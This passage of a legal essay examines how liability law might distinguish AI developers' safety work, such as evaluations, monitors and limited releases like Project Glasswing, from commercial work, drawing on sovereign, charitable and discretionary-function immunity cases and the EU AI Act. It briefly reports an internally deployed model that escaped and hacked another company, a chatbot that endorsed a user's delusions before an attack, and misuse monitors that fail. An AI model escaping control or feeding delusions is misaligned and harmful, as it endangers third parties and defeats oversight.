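| Evaluation of hacking or biological capability | Yes | Partial: yes. Primary: probably. Sole: only if the scores never help sales | Yes | Yes, before release | Only if the evaluation itself injures someone |
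| Live monitoring of users | Unclear if customers review the alerts | Partial: yes. Primary: probably. Sole: no | Yes | No | No, because there must be users to monitor |
| Safety filter sold as a product | Often no | Partial: yes. Primary: doubtful. Sole: no | Filter yes, sale no | No, once it is on sale | No |
| Limited release to defenders | No | Partial: yes. Primary: arguable. Sole: no | No, because it is a release | Depends on the definition of release | No |

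Everything in the table counts as safety work if safety only has to be part of the purpose, and almost nothing does if safety has to be the sole purpose. Only a rule that requires safety to be the primary purpose distinguishes between the activities, but its results are also the least certain. Evaluating dangerous capabilities comes closest to qualifying under all three rules.

### Project Glasswing

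The limited release in the last row is based on a real one. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on April 7, announced that selected organisations would get access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company did not plan to make generally available. The model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and other partners would use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had similar tools. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access.

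The safety benefit was substantial. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) reports that Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations, each of which first had to meet the company's security requirements.

The project had a commercial side from the start. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay $25 for every million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 for every million it produced. The company eventually wanted to let its users deploy such models safely at scale. Axios reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that organisations had spent two months lobbying for access and that OpenAI already had a similar two-tier system. In August Anthropic widened access again and offered another $35 million in credits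 to groups that help secure open-source software (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). In October it moved the project's members into a permanent programme with three levels of access. Vetted customers can now buy Mythos 5.2 for $8 per million tokens sent and $40 per million produced.

Under a primary-purpose rule, Anthropic would have had a strong case in April and a weaker one by December, although the safety project became a business gradually. A timing test would be clear only once the legislature had chosen first outside access or general availability as the cutoff. The exception in SB 53 would probably not apply, because it covers people who develop or evaluate the model, and the partners were using the model to examine their own software.

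The limited release also carried a risk. Later in April, Anthropic said it was investigating a report that unauthorised users had reached the model through an outside vendor, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'*, citing Bloomberg, adds that the group had relied on someone with permission to evaluate Anthropic's models for another company. The group reportedly had no interest in malicious use.

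Suppose an intruder had instead used the model to attack a hospital. An identity test might favour Anthropic, because the access began with an outside evaluator. Under a causation test, the court would attribute the injury to safety work if the evaluator would have had access even without the release to defenders, and to the release otherwise. In either case, the hospital would probably have to rely on negligence, because lending a model to a trusted tester is not a commercial distribution. Ramakrishnan argues that a developer can be negligent if it fails to check whom it trusts.

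### Two ways to get the answer wrong

A test for safety work can err by protecting commercial risk-taking or by leaving useful safety work unprotected. The first error deprives people injured by a model of some or all of their claim, and the second discourages work that might have prevented injuries. The harm from each error depends on which protection the law gives safety work. For example, wrongly granting immunity usually harms an injured person more than wrongly keeping a report out of evidence.

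A rule that protects any work done partly for safety is the most likely to protect commercial risk-taking, because nearly every release teaches the developer something about safety. A rule that protects only work done solely for safety would exclude much real safety work, since a company that expects to sell a model almost always has some commercial reason for making it safer. A rule based on the work's primary purpose can protect too much or too little. A court would also need internal emails and testimony to apply it, so a company might have to hand over the records that the law was meant to protect.

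A test based on who does the work could protect a safety team member who carelessly approves a launch, while leaving a product engineer at the same company who repairs a dangerous flaw exposed to liability. Limiting protection to outside evaluators would reduce the first problem but leave out most safety work, which developers do themselves.

The timing test has a serious flaw because it protects everything a developer does with a model before release, even plainly commercial work. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that never releases a model but uses it as a sales agent on online message boards. While trying to sell the company's other chatbots, the model endorses a man's delusions about his brother, and the man attacks the brother.

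The same test would also expose monitoring and repairs after release to liability. Strauss and colleagues found that only 4% of corporate papers dealt with high-stakes areas of real-world use such as medicine, finance and persuasion. They counted publications, so the figure is weak evidence of how much unpublished monitoring companies do. But if companies already concentrate on laboratory testing, the law should not give them another reason to neglect what happens when people use their models.

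An activity test, which protects listed activities, is easier to apply, but the list can go out of date. A list from 2020 might have left out automated monitors that watch other AI models. The test can also protect a listed activity that the company did mainly for sales, such as running a hacking benchmark to get a number for an advertisement. This may not matter much, because the benchmark is still useful and the advertisement itself is not on the list.

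The causation test is the least likely to protect commercial risk-taking, because a company remains liable whenever the injury depended on its supplying the model. It also protects safety work the least, and would not help a developer that worries about its own test report appearing in a lawsuit over a released chatbot.

Uncertainty about legal protection can deter safety testing even when courts eventually reach the right answer. Suppose a test costs a company $3 million, and legal protection would save it $5 million in expected liability. If the company is sure of the protection, it runs the test. If its lawyers think there is only a 40% chance that a judge will find safety to have been the primary purpose, the protection is worth $2 million, and a company that cares only about its own costs does not run the test. A clear list of what counts as safety work, even if it is sometimes wrong,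 could therefore produce more testing than a flexible standard that judges apply well.

### Relabelling

Critics can object that companies would try to fit other work into any protected category. A company could rename a product team, write a memo about the safety value of an early launch, or describe its first customers as testers. Ramakrishnan notes that developers might use their own models to trade on financial markets. If the rule defined safety work broadly, a company could call the trading an evaluation of the model's financial abilities and claim protection for any losses it caused.

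A research label may be partly accurate, which makes it harder to decide whether the work counts as safety work. Anthropic called the early phase of Project Glasswing a research preview, and it did learn from how its partners used the model. But the same phrase could also describe a trial period for future customers, even if the company had no intention of avoiding liability.

One reply is to classify work by facts that a company cannot change by renaming it. A statute could base the distinction on whether the recipients paid, whether they could use the model for ordinary business, and whether the team wrote down its test plan before it began. The trading example would easily count as commercial under these criteria, because the company was trading for profit. The criteria would be less reliable for Project Glasswing, where usage was free at first, because companies often give things away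 to win customers. Payment is not a sure sign of commercial work either, since an honest evaluator might pay for access to remain independent.

Another answer is certification by outside auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for auditors of AI companies and a body to oversee them, modelled on the one for auditors of American public companies. They would require auditors to disclose financial ties and would use standard contracts to stop developers from shopping for a friendly auditor. They also recommend safe harbors for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided that auditors follow established best practices and the protection leaves no gap in liability.

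Certification would be better at establishing the quality of a test than its purpose. An auditor can check whether a red team tried enough attacks, but finding out why the company ordered the exercise may require emails and candid interviews. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and consider the top two not yet feasible. An auditor can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, so for now a certificate would depend partly on the company's own account of what it was doing. Many outside testers also have close ties to developers, which is another reason to be cautious about certificates.

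A legislature could also make the company prove that its work qualifies, so that it would get no protection if the evidence were evenly balanced. California's standard jury instruction on design defects, which Ramakrishnan quotes, is a precedent. Once a plaintiff shows that a product's design was a substantial factor in the injury, the manufacturer loses unless it proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The same reasoning applies here because the developer knows why it did the work and has the records. But some genuine safety work would fail to qualify for lack of records, and small developers would probably suffer most.

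These replies are fairly persuasive for an activity test, particularly if the list excludes the decision to release. They are much less persuasive for a partial-purpose rule, because the company could often truthfully prove that safety was one of its reasons. Relabelling is hardest under the causation test, because renaming a team does not change the fact that the company sold the model that injured the plaintiff.

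### A monitor that misses an attack

The causation test has a different weakness, because one injury can depend on both safety work and commercial work. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer sells access to several public models and uses another model internally to detect misuse. Someone uses a public model to attack critical infrastructure, and the internal model fails to detect it.

Ramakrishnan uses the monitor example to criticise products liability. If the monitor is a component of the product that the developer sold, a defect in it can make the developer liable. But it would be strained to call the monitor part of the public product if it ran on separate machines, checked all the developer's models, including those that only staff use, and never sent its conclusions back to the models. Ramakrishnan thinks it is undesirable for liability to depend on such technical details. Under negligence,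 a court could simply ask whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

The same difficulty would arise if the law protected safety work. The monitor is safety work by almost any definition, and selling access to the public model is commercial work. The attacker would not have had the model without the sale, and the company might have stopped him if its monitor had been better. Both acts were necessary for the injury, so neither is the single cause. Courts often divide damages between several defendants, but here one company did both.

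Adding human reviewers makes the acts even harder to separate. Ramakrishnan describes software that flags suspicious use for employees to check. The company can make up for less accurate software by having more employees check its results. A court that examined only the software or only the reviewers could therefore misjudge the whole system. Brundage and colleagues warn auditors about the same mistake, which they call an abstraction error.

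Protecting the monitor separately could also lead to worse engineering. If immunity covered only monitors that were not part of a product, a developer would have a reason to keep its monitor from interacting with the public model. A monitor that can interrupt an attack is more useful than one that only reports it, but it is more obviously part of the product.

A legislature could avoid this by treating every mixed injury as commercial, as the wording of the earlier causation test does. The victims of the infrastructure attack could then sue in ordinary negligence, and the company could cite its monitor as evidence of care. Only injuries that would have happened without any commercial activity would receive special treatment. There have been some real examples in 2026, when evaluations of hacking ability reached the systems of outside organisations, as Alspach (2026) reported in *5 Things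 To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*. But the special treatment would not apply to the chatbot lawsuits now in court, which all concern publicly released models.

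## How courts have sorted governmental, charitable and commercial acts

Judges have sorted acts by function for well over a century, mostly in suits against governments and charities, because the law protected some of what these bodies did and treated the rest as ordinary business. Some of the rules still work, but others failed because judges could not apply them consistently.

### Foreign states as traders

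American courts once gave foreign governments immunity from nearly every suit. In 1952 the State Department endorsed a narrower rule, under which a foreign state is immune for its sovereign acts but not for its commercial ones. A department lawyer later justified the rule to Congress by saying that a government that enters the market should pay for the accidents it causes there. Justice Byron White quoted that testimony in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Saudi Arabia v. Nelson* (1993). Congress wrote the rule into the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, which tells courts to decide whether conduct is commercial by its "nature" and not its "purpose" (28 U.S.C. 1603(d)).

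The U.S. Supreme Court distinguished an act's purpose from its nature in *Republic of Argentina v. Weltover* (1992). Argentina had promised to sell dollars to local businesses at a fixed price so they could repay foreign debts. In 1982 it did not have enough dollars, so it offered the creditors government bonds. When the bonds came due in 1986, it ran short again and postponed payment. Two Panamanian companies and a Swiss bank, which held $1.3 million of the bonds, sued for breach of contract. Argentina argued that issuing the bonds was a governmental act because it was meant to address a national shortage of foreign currency. The justices unanimously held that this purpose did not matter and looked instead at the act's nature, which they defined as its outward form. Private investors could hold and trade these bonds like any others, so issuing them was commercial.

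Argentina also objected that the line between an act's nature and its purpose was artificial, and a federal appeals court had already written that an act's purpose is often its essence. The justices accepted that the two might be hard to separate but said the statute required courts to separate them, which settled the case without really answering the objection.

An advantage of a rule based on the nature of the act is that a court could classify an AI developer's release without examining the company's motives, so neither internal emails nor a memo about good intentions would affect the result. Under this rule, Project Glasswing would be commercial however sincere Anthropic's concern for security, because Anthropic was supplying access to software, as software companies do. The free usage at the start would probably not change that, because *Weltover* also held that an act can be commercial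 even if the state receives less than fair value.

The rule works less well for testing. A red-team exercise and a customer's trial can look identical from outside, since in both someone sends prompts to a model and records its answers. The rule for foreign states also relies on comparing a state's conduct with that of private businesses. AI developers are private businesses, so by that standard everything they do is commercial. A legislature that wanted to judge their work by its nature would have to specify, probably in a list, which conduct counts as safety work.

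### Which act is the suit about?

Even an act's outward form can be disputed, as it was in *Nelson*. Scott Nelson, an American, monitored the safety of equipment at a state-owned hospital in Riyadh. According to his complaint, he found defects in the oxygen and nitrous oxide lines that could have caused a fire, and hospital officials told him to ignore them. After he kept reporting the problem, Saudi agents arrested him, tortured him and held him for 39 days. Saudi Arabia said it had arrested him for lying about his qualifications.

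The majority held that Saudi Arabia was immune because only a state can exercise police power. Nelson argued that the hospital was retaliating against an employee, but the majority said this was an argument about purpose. Justice White disagreed, though he supported the result for another reason. He wrote that running a hospital is a business and that private employers also punish whistleblowers. He assumed that the majority would have called the same beating commercial if the hospital had hired thugs to do it. White and the majority both applied the nature rule, but the majority described the conduct as policing, while White described it as workplace discipline.

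The case also bears on the causation test, under which a developer stays liable for any injury that would not have happened without its commercial work. Nelson would not have been in Riyadh if the hospital had not recruited him in the United States, and everyone accepted that recruitment was at least arguably commercial. But the statute lifts immunity only when a suit is "based upon" commercial activity, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that a suit is based upon the acts that make up the legal wrong. Nelson was not suing over his recruitment, even though it had led to his injuries.

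Suppose a statute gave developers immunity from claims "based upon" safety work, and the brother injured by the deluded chatbot user sued the developer for monitoring the conversations carelessly. The attack would not have happened without the sale of the chatbot, but the claim is about the monitoring, so the developer might escape liability. A legislature that wanted the causation test would have to say so explicitly.

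The brother's lawyers could respond by suing over the sale of a dangerous chatbot without a warning. The Nelsons made a similar claim, that the hospital should have warned Mr. Nelson what might happen if he reported hazards. The majority called this a "semantic ploy". The argument would be much stronger against a chatbot company, because products liability already covers sellers who fail to warn. Companies would have a reason to relabel their work as safety work, and plaintiffs to relabel their claims as commercial. The majority expressly left open what should happen when a claim contains both kinds of act.

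### Lighthouses, water and buses

American courts long divided the work of cities in a similar way. A city was immune when it performed a governmental function, such as policing, and liable when it performed a proprietary one, such as running a business. The distinction let courts keep the old rule that nobody could sue the sovereign, but soften it.

The federal government asked the U.S. Supreme Court for a version of this rule in *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955). The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the United States for its employees' negligence, much as they could sue a private person. In October 1951 a tug ran aground on Chandeleur Island, off the Gulf coast, and seawater did $62,659.70 of damage to the fertiliser on its barge. The plaintiffs alleged that the Coast Guard had failed to notice that the island's lighthouse was not working. The government replied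 that running a lighthouse was a "uniquely governmental" function.

The Court rejected this argument by five votes to four. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that it would push federal courts into a "quagmire" from which state courts had never escaped. The District of Columbia, for example, had been liable for neglecting a sidewalk but not for carelessly sprinkling the streets. He imagined a petty officer on his way to inspect the lighthouse. The officer runs over a pedestrian, trips over a wire and injures someone, forgets to check a connection, and makes a spark that sets fire to a barge. On the government's theory, it would be liable for only some of these mistakes, although the officer made them all on the same trip.

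In a comparable AI case, an engineer evaluating a model might expose a customer's data while preparing the test, let the model damage another company's computers, and overlook a dangerous result. A law that protected "evaluation" would have to cover all three mistakes or give a reason for separating them.

Thirty years later, the U.S. Supreme Court abandoned a related distinction in *Garcia v. San Antonio Metropolitan Transit Authority* (1985), which is unrelated to the chatbot case of the same name. In 1976 the Court had held that Congress could not impose minimum wage and overtime rules on the states' "traditional governmental functions", and it now had to decide whether a city's bus system was one. Lower courts had counted licensing drivers and running an airport as traditional functions, but not regulating traffic or running a mental health facility. The Court had also been inconsistent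 in tax cases. In 1911 it said that supplying water was not an essential function of government, and 26 years later it said the opposite, though the legal standard had not changed.

A five-to-four majority called the approach "unsound in principle and unworkable in practice". It considered several replacements and rejected them all, including one that would have protected only "necessary" services, meaning those that the market would not provide adequately. The majority doubted that judges were equipped to identify such services. The same doubt applies to defining safety work as whatever a company would do too little of if left alone, a definition that some economists might find attractive.

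*Garcia* is weaker evidence than its language suggests. Much of its reasoning was about federalism. The majority did not want unelected judges to choose which state policies deserved protection, a concern that has no equivalent for a private company. Neither decision bound state courts in suits against cities, and some states still use the old distinction. The inconsistent rulings are still relevant, because they came from asking judges to apply words such as "traditional" and "essential" with little guidance, and "safety" would be just as vague in a statute that did not define it.

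### Safety inspectors and required tests

The Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims about a "discretionary function or duty", even if an official abused the discretion. Congress wanted to stop judges from using tort suits to second-guess political decisions. This exception is the closest precedent for AI developers' safety work, because several of its leading cases are about testing and inspection.

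In an early case, *Dalehite v. United States* (1953), the victims of a disastrous fertiliser explosion sued the government, which had directed the fertiliser's production for export after the Second World War. According to the later summary in *Collins v. United States*, the discretionary function exception covered the government's choice not to experiment further to find out how explosive the fertiliser was.

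The U.S. Supreme Court extended this protection to aircraft inspection in *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984). In 1973, 124 of the 135 people on a Boeing 707 died after a fire started in a lavatory. The plaintiffs said the government had carelessly approved a towel bin that could not contain a fire, although federal rules required it to. In the same decision, the Court ruled on a 1968 crash that killed four people in a small plane with a badly installed cabin heater. Nothing in the record showed that an inspector had looked at the bin or the heater.

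The Federal Aviation Administration had fewer than 400 engineers for this work, and one manufacturer estimated that getting one large aircraft approved would take about 300,000 drawings and changes. The agency therefore made manufacturers do the testing and only spot-checked the results. The Court unanimously held that the exception protected both the decision to rely on spot checks and the inspectors' choices about what to check, because each involved balancing safety against limited staff and money. In *Holbrook v. United States* (2012), a federal appeals court still applied the exception to an inspector's certification of an aircraft.

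The U.S. Supreme Court's *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) reached the opposite result. Kevan Berkovitz was two months old when he took an oral polio vaccine and caught polio from it. The disease left him almost completely paralysed and unable to breathe without a respirator. His family alleged that one federal agency had licensed the vaccine without first receiving test data that the manufacturer was required to submit. They also alleged that another agency had knowingly released the unsafe batch that injured him, despite having a policy of testing every batch and blocking unsafe ones.

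The Court asked whether the officials had a choice and, if so, whether it was the kind of choice that involves public policy. Officials have no choice when a statute, a regulation or the agency's own policy tells them exactly what to do. So if the family's allegations were true, the exception did not bar their claims. If the agency had instead received all the data and wrongly concluded that the vaccine met the standards, the exception would apply only if reaching that conclusion involved a policy judgment.

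The outcomes differ because the exception is meant to keep courts from making policy for agencies. A court would be doing that if it decided how many aircraft parts the FAA should inspect, but when it asks whether an agency received the required test data, it is enforcing a policy that Congress or the agency has already made.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Gaubert* (1991), a shareholder sued the United States over federal regulators' supervision of a savings and loan association that had become insolvent. A lower court had held that the exception covered planning policy but not the day-to-day running of a business. The justices rejected this distinction because daily management also requires choosing between permissible courses of action. They added that if the rules give an official discretion, courts must presume that the official used it for policy reasons. The official's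 actual reasons are irrelevant, so long as the decision is "susceptible to policy analysis". Some decisions are not, such as those of an official who causes an accident by driving carelessly. The Ninth Circuit's *O'Toole v. U.S.* (2002) explains that such an official has used discretion, but not in a way related to public policy.

Critics argue that *Gaubert* protects too much. Sisk (2025), in *Immunity for Imaginary Policy in Tort Claims Against the Federal Government*, contends that lower courts regularly excuse ordinary negligence by citing policy reasons that officials could have had but did not. *Susceptible to Faulty Analysis* (1997) proposed protecting a decision only if officials had authority to consider policy and actually did so.

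Under both *Gaubert* and *Weltover*, courts ignore motive, but with opposite effects. Argentina lost its immunity in *Weltover* because its act looked commercial, even though its reason was public-spirited. Under *Gaubert*, the government can keep its immunity without a good reason if its act looks like policy. With AI developers, it would therefore be much safer to use an act's nature to remove protection than to grant it. A rule that every paid release is commercial, whatever its purpose, is hard to abuse, but a rule that everything resembling an evaluation is safety work would protect a test that the company ran for show.

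### A similar rule for developers

A legislature could borrow the distinction in *Berkovitz* and protect a developer's reasonable choices about how to test, but not its failure to run a test the law requires. This would partly answer Pierce's objection that courts are bad at deciding how much testing is enough. If a regulator had specified a test for biological weapons risk, a court would only have to find out whether the company had run it.

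Few such requirements exist for AI models today, though the California and New York statutes require the largest developers to write safety frameworks. A court could treat a company's own framework as binding, much as *Berkovitz* treated the vaccine agency's alleged policy. But that would give developers a reason to write vague frameworks. A company that promised to test every new version before release would lose its protection if it missed one, but would have kept it had it promised only to test "where appropriate." The law would have to set some minimum tests itself to avoid rewarding vagueness.

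Copying the whole exception would be a mistake, because it protects even careless choices. OpenAI could describe the shortened testing alleged in *Raine* as a decision about how to allocate limited staff and time, which closely resembles what the FAA's inspectors did in *Varig*. Under a presumption like the one in *Gaubert*, it might not have to show that anyone had thought about the risks. If courts also followed *Dalehite*, a developer would be immune even for deciding not to investigate a danger, which would considerably strengthen the incentive to stay ignorant.

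Much would also depend on which decision the court examined. In *Shansky v. United States* (1999), the First Circuit said that a court must begin by identifying the conduct that allegedly caused the harm. There, the plaintiff blamed the National Park Service for leaving out safety measures when it renovated a trading post in 1970. In a suit against an AI developer, the same facts could support a complaint about too little testing or a complaint about launching a poorly tested product. If only the testing decision were protected, the court's choice between the two decisions could determine who won.

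### Hospitals' medical and administrative acts

Charities used to have their own immunity. The New York Court of Appeals' *Bing v. Thunig* (1957) traces it to a Massachusetts case in which a student doctor had operated carelessly on a charity patient. Relying only on an English decision, the Massachusetts court reasoned that donations to the hospital formed a trust fund, which could not go to other uses such as paying damages.

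New York's courts developed a different reason for protecting hospitals. In *Schloendorff v. Society of N.Y. Hosp.* (1914), a patient sued a charitable hospital because a surgeon had operated on her without her consent. The New York Court of Appeals held that the hospital was not liable, because its doctors and nurses treated patients as independent professionals whose services the hospital had arranged, not as its servants. The hospital remained responsible for administrative work, so the outcome of a suit came to depend on whether the careless act was medical or administrative.

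The distinction between administrative and medical acts soon produced absurd results. Rulings that include *Berg v. New York Soc. for Relief of the Ruptured and Crippled* treated giving blood to the wrong patient as administrative, but giving the wrong blood to the right patient as medical. A hospital was liable if its staff ignored a doctor's order to put side rails on a bed, but it could be immune if there was no order and the nurses carelessly failed to use them. Judges disagreed about *Berg* itself, which concerned a hospital laboratory's mistaken blood test. The intermediate appeals court ruled for the hospital, although a dissenting judge called the mistake administrative and remarked that its source made no difference to the people it injured. New York's highest court then reversed.

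The same court abandoned the distinction a year later, in *Bing v. Thunig*. Isabel Bing suffered burns during an operation after nurses failed to remove linen contaminated with a flammable antiseptic. Chief Judge Albert Conway, concurring, saw no need to change the law. He classified the nurses' failure as administrative, which was enough to make the hospital liable. But Judge Stanley Fuld, writing for the majority, questioned the rule's "wisdom and workability", and the court overruled it. Since then, New York hospitals, like other employers, have been liable for their employees' negligence in both kinds of work.

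Conway's approach helps explain why the rulings had become inconsistent. A judge who thought a patient deserved compensation could often call the mistake administrative, and each such decision made the categories harder to understand. Courts might do the same with safety work. If a developer were immune from liability for monitoring, a judge who sympathised with the injured brother would be tempted to call the monitor part of the product.

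In the hospital cases, a nurse could perform a medical act and an administrative one within minutes for the same patient, just as an engineer can improve a model's safety and its sales appeal in the same training run. These labels reveal little about how careful the person was. But the distinction between medical and administrative acts was hard to maintain because it decided whether the patient could recover anything from the hospital. A distinction that affected only punitive damages or the use of a particular document might last longer, because less would depend on each classification.

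Most states have since abolished or limited charitable immunity. Massachusetts, where the trust-fund theory took hold, now caps a charity's liability but lifts the cap for activities that are primarily commercial. This rule is fairly close to a distinction between safety work and commercial work, though it applies only to charities.

### Protecting a business

The reasons for these protections mostly do not fit an AI company. Nobody elected its managers, so a court can review their decisions without interfering with democratic government. Juries in negligence cases ordinarily decide whether a business balanced safety and cost reasonably. Damages would come from investors, customers or insurers, not from money donated to care for the sick.

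One reason for shielding the government from liability also applies to AI developers' safety work. In *Varig*, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated an earlier statement that Congress wanted to avoid liability that would "seriously handicap efficient government operations". A developer could make the same argument about its safety work, especially since much of the benefit goes to the public and not to the company. But the FAA did not make money from the aircraft it approved, while a developer profits from the models it tests and can treat the cost of careful testing as part of the cost of selling them.

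The aircraft case shows that the law can protect an inspector without protecting the manufacturer. The Court stressed that the duty to test remained with the company that built the aircraft, and the exception protected only the government. If a federal agency spot-checked AI models and missed a danger, the exception would probably protect the agency, while people injured by the model could still sue the developer.

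A large judgment could close a donor-funded organisation that evaluates models, and the organisation earns nothing when a model sells. The old argument for protecting charities is therefore stronger for these evaluators than for developers. Evaluators could buy insurance, as hospitals do, but insurers may find it hard to price the risk of missing a danger that scientists cannot yet measure.

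## Exemptions for research and testing before sale

Several areas of law already depend on whether a company has sold a product, which is usually easier to establish than whether an act was governmental or medical. In the United States, products liability applies only once a business has sold or otherwise distributed the product. The EU's rules on AI exempt much of the research and testing that companies do before a product reaches the market. A developer that has sold nothing may therefore avoid a regulator's requirements or one kind of lawsuit, but it can almost always be sued for ordinary negligence if its testing injures someone.

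### The sale requirement in American law

American courts often rely on the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, published in 1998. Section 1 contains the sale requirement, and section 20 explains what counts as distribution. A company can distribute a product without charging for it if it does so to promote the product's use or some other commercial activity, so a free trial for likely customers could qualify. Some states have extended products liability to leases and loans, but according to Ramakrishnan these extensions have covered only businesses in the chain of distribution with a commercial motive.

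A developer can be liable in negligence for a dangerous model it has not distributed in this sense. Suppose an employee steals the weights from a developer with poor security and uses the model to kill many people. Products liability does not apply because the developer has sold nothing, but negligence does. Courts sometimes refuse to make one person pay for another's crime, but they are often willing to impose liability when the criminal stole something highly dangerous from the defendant and severe harm was foreseeable. Ramakrishnan cites *United States v. Stevens* (2008), in which the Florida Supreme Court recognised that whoever holds anthrax has a duty to guard against its theft. The widow of a man killed in the 2001 anthrax attacks had sued, alleging that the bacteria came from a government research laboratory. The court did not treat the laboratory's research as a reason to excuse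 it from that duty.

The result is the same if a developer sends the weights to a government agency for classified safety tests and a foreign adversary intercepts them on the way. In a similar delivery, OpenAI representatives accompanied by armed security carried the weights of its o3 model to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases, though for use on a supercomputer there, not for safety testing. Carelessly lending the weights to an outside tester can also be negligent.

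Negligence law also applies to weights published without a commercial motive and to the internal sales agent that endorsed a man's delusions about his brother. Internal deployment has already caused harm outside the developer. Ramakrishnan reports that one internally deployed model escaped and hacked into another company.

Courts could close these gaps by treating storage, lending and internal use as forms of distribution. Ramakrishnan thinks the side effects would be bad, because products liability applies to everyone who passes a defective product along. Suppose a developer releases a model for free, without a commercial motive, and a hobbyist builds it into a free app that tells a suicidal user about tall buildings nearby. If that release counts as distribution, the app probably does too, and the hobbyist could be liable without having been careless. Judges could make an exception for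 hobbyists, but each exception would make the law less predictable.

An injured person often loses little by having to prove negligence, since the usual test for design defects is similar. The difference matters most when the victim has no evidence of carelessness apart from what the model did. Ramakrishnan thinks the injured brother should be able to reach a jury anyway, and he proposes a new negligence rule for such cases. If a model did something closely resembling a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly fell short of the safe performance people could legitimately expect, the jury could find the developer careless without further proof. Products liability already has a similar rule for products that malfunction. If courts adopted one for negligence, it would matter much less whether the developer had sold the model.

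### EU rules on regulation and compensation

The EU deals with safety requirements and compensation in separate laws. The AI Act (current text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) sets requirements for certain AI systems and models, and regulators enforce it with fines. Compensation depends on each country's liability law and on the EU's Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024), under which the maker of a defective product is liable without proof of carelessness. A developer can therefore be exempt from regulation and still have to compensate the people it injures.

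| Provision | What it covers | What the developer avoids | What an injured person can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 2(6) | Systems and models built and used only for scientific research and development | The whole Act | Sue under ordinary liability law |
| AI Act, Article 2(8) | Research, testing and development before a system or model is on the market or in service | The Act, for those activities | Sue under ordinary liability law |
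| AI Act, Article 57(12) | Experiments in a programme supervised by a regulator | Fines, if it follows the agreed plan and guidance | Sue under ordinary liability law |
| AI Act, Article 60 | Approved testing in real-world conditions | Having the test treated as a market release | Sue under ordinary liability law |
| Directive, Article 11(1)(a) | Products that the maker has neither placed on the market nor put into service | Liability under the directive | Sue under other national rules, such as those on fault |
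| Directive, Article 2(2) | Open-source software developed or supplied non-commercially | Liability under the directive | Sue under other national rules, such as those on fault |

Article 2(6) exempts AI only if its sole purpose is scientific research and development, so it is of little use to a company that hopes to sell what it builds. A developer might argue that a model used only to speed up its own AI research qualifies. But if the developer also expects that research to improve its products, a regulator could reasonably reply that science was not the model's only purpose.

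Article 2(8) is broader because it exempts work based on when it is done, regardless of whether the developer's motive is safety or profit. It covers "research, testing or development" before a model is placed on the market or put into service. A red-team exercise in that period is exempt even if it also determines a launch date, and so is an experiment meant only to make the model more profitable. The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and other EU law still applies to the exempt work.

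It is debatable when this exemption ends. The Act defines putting a system into service to include supplying it "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose", which could cover a company's staff using the system for their work. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, argues that the Act can apply as soon as a developer deploys a system internally. It adds that the Act might also apply to a foreign developer that runs a system outside the EU and makes the output available to staff in the EU.

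That argument is stronger for AI systems than for the general-purpose models they run on. The Act's definition of "putting into service" mentions only systems. Its definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in AGORA's unofficial copy, *EU AI Act* (2024), excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, adds that the duties for models should not apply when a model is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to serving customers and do not affect people's rights. A developer could therefore keep a powerful model for its own researchers and plausibly claim that those duties had not begun.

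The Act also lets companies experiment under supervision in a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which a company develops and tests a system under a plan agreed with a regulator. A participant that keeps to the plan and follows the regulator's guidance in good faith cannot be fined for breaking the Act. But under Article 57(12), as reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, participants remain liable for any damage their experiments do to third parties.

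Article 60 lets companies test high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, on people who have given informed consent. If the company meets the conditions, the test does not count as placing the system on the market. If the test goes wrong, the company must reduce the danger immediately or stop. It also remains liable for damage caused during the test, according to the text published by Mishcon de Reya, another law firm. Both articles give companies some regulatory relief while they experiment, but neither reduces their liability to people they injure.

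The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, left the two research exemptions and both rules on liability unchanged. It gave countries until 2 August 2027 to have a sandbox running, allowed the EU's AI Office to run one of its own, and made real-world testing available for AI in more kinds of regulated product, such as medical devices.

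### First use under the new directive

The new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date fixed by a correction published in May 2026. The EU repeals its 1985 directive the next day, but the old rules continue to govern earlier products. The Digital Omnibus amended three regulations but not this directive. Developers often update their models, so courts may have to decide when an updated chatbot becomes a new product.

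To avoid liability under the EU's product liability directive, the maker of an unreleased product has to prove that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Placing a product on the market means first supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Putting it into service means first using it in the Union in the course of a commercial activity, if it was not already on the market. The definition of a manufacturer expressly includes a company that develops a product for its own use. So if a developer used its own unreleased sales agent in Germany and the agent's messages led to an attack, the victim might have a claim under the directive, although an American victim of the same model would have no products liability claim.

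The EU's highest court had already reached a similar result under the 1985 directive, in *Veedfald* (2001). Staff at a Danish hospital prepared a kidney for transplant by flushing it with a defective fluid, which ruined the organ. Another hospital with the same public owner had made the fluid, and nobody had offered it for sale. The court held that using it to treat a patient was enough to put it into circulation.

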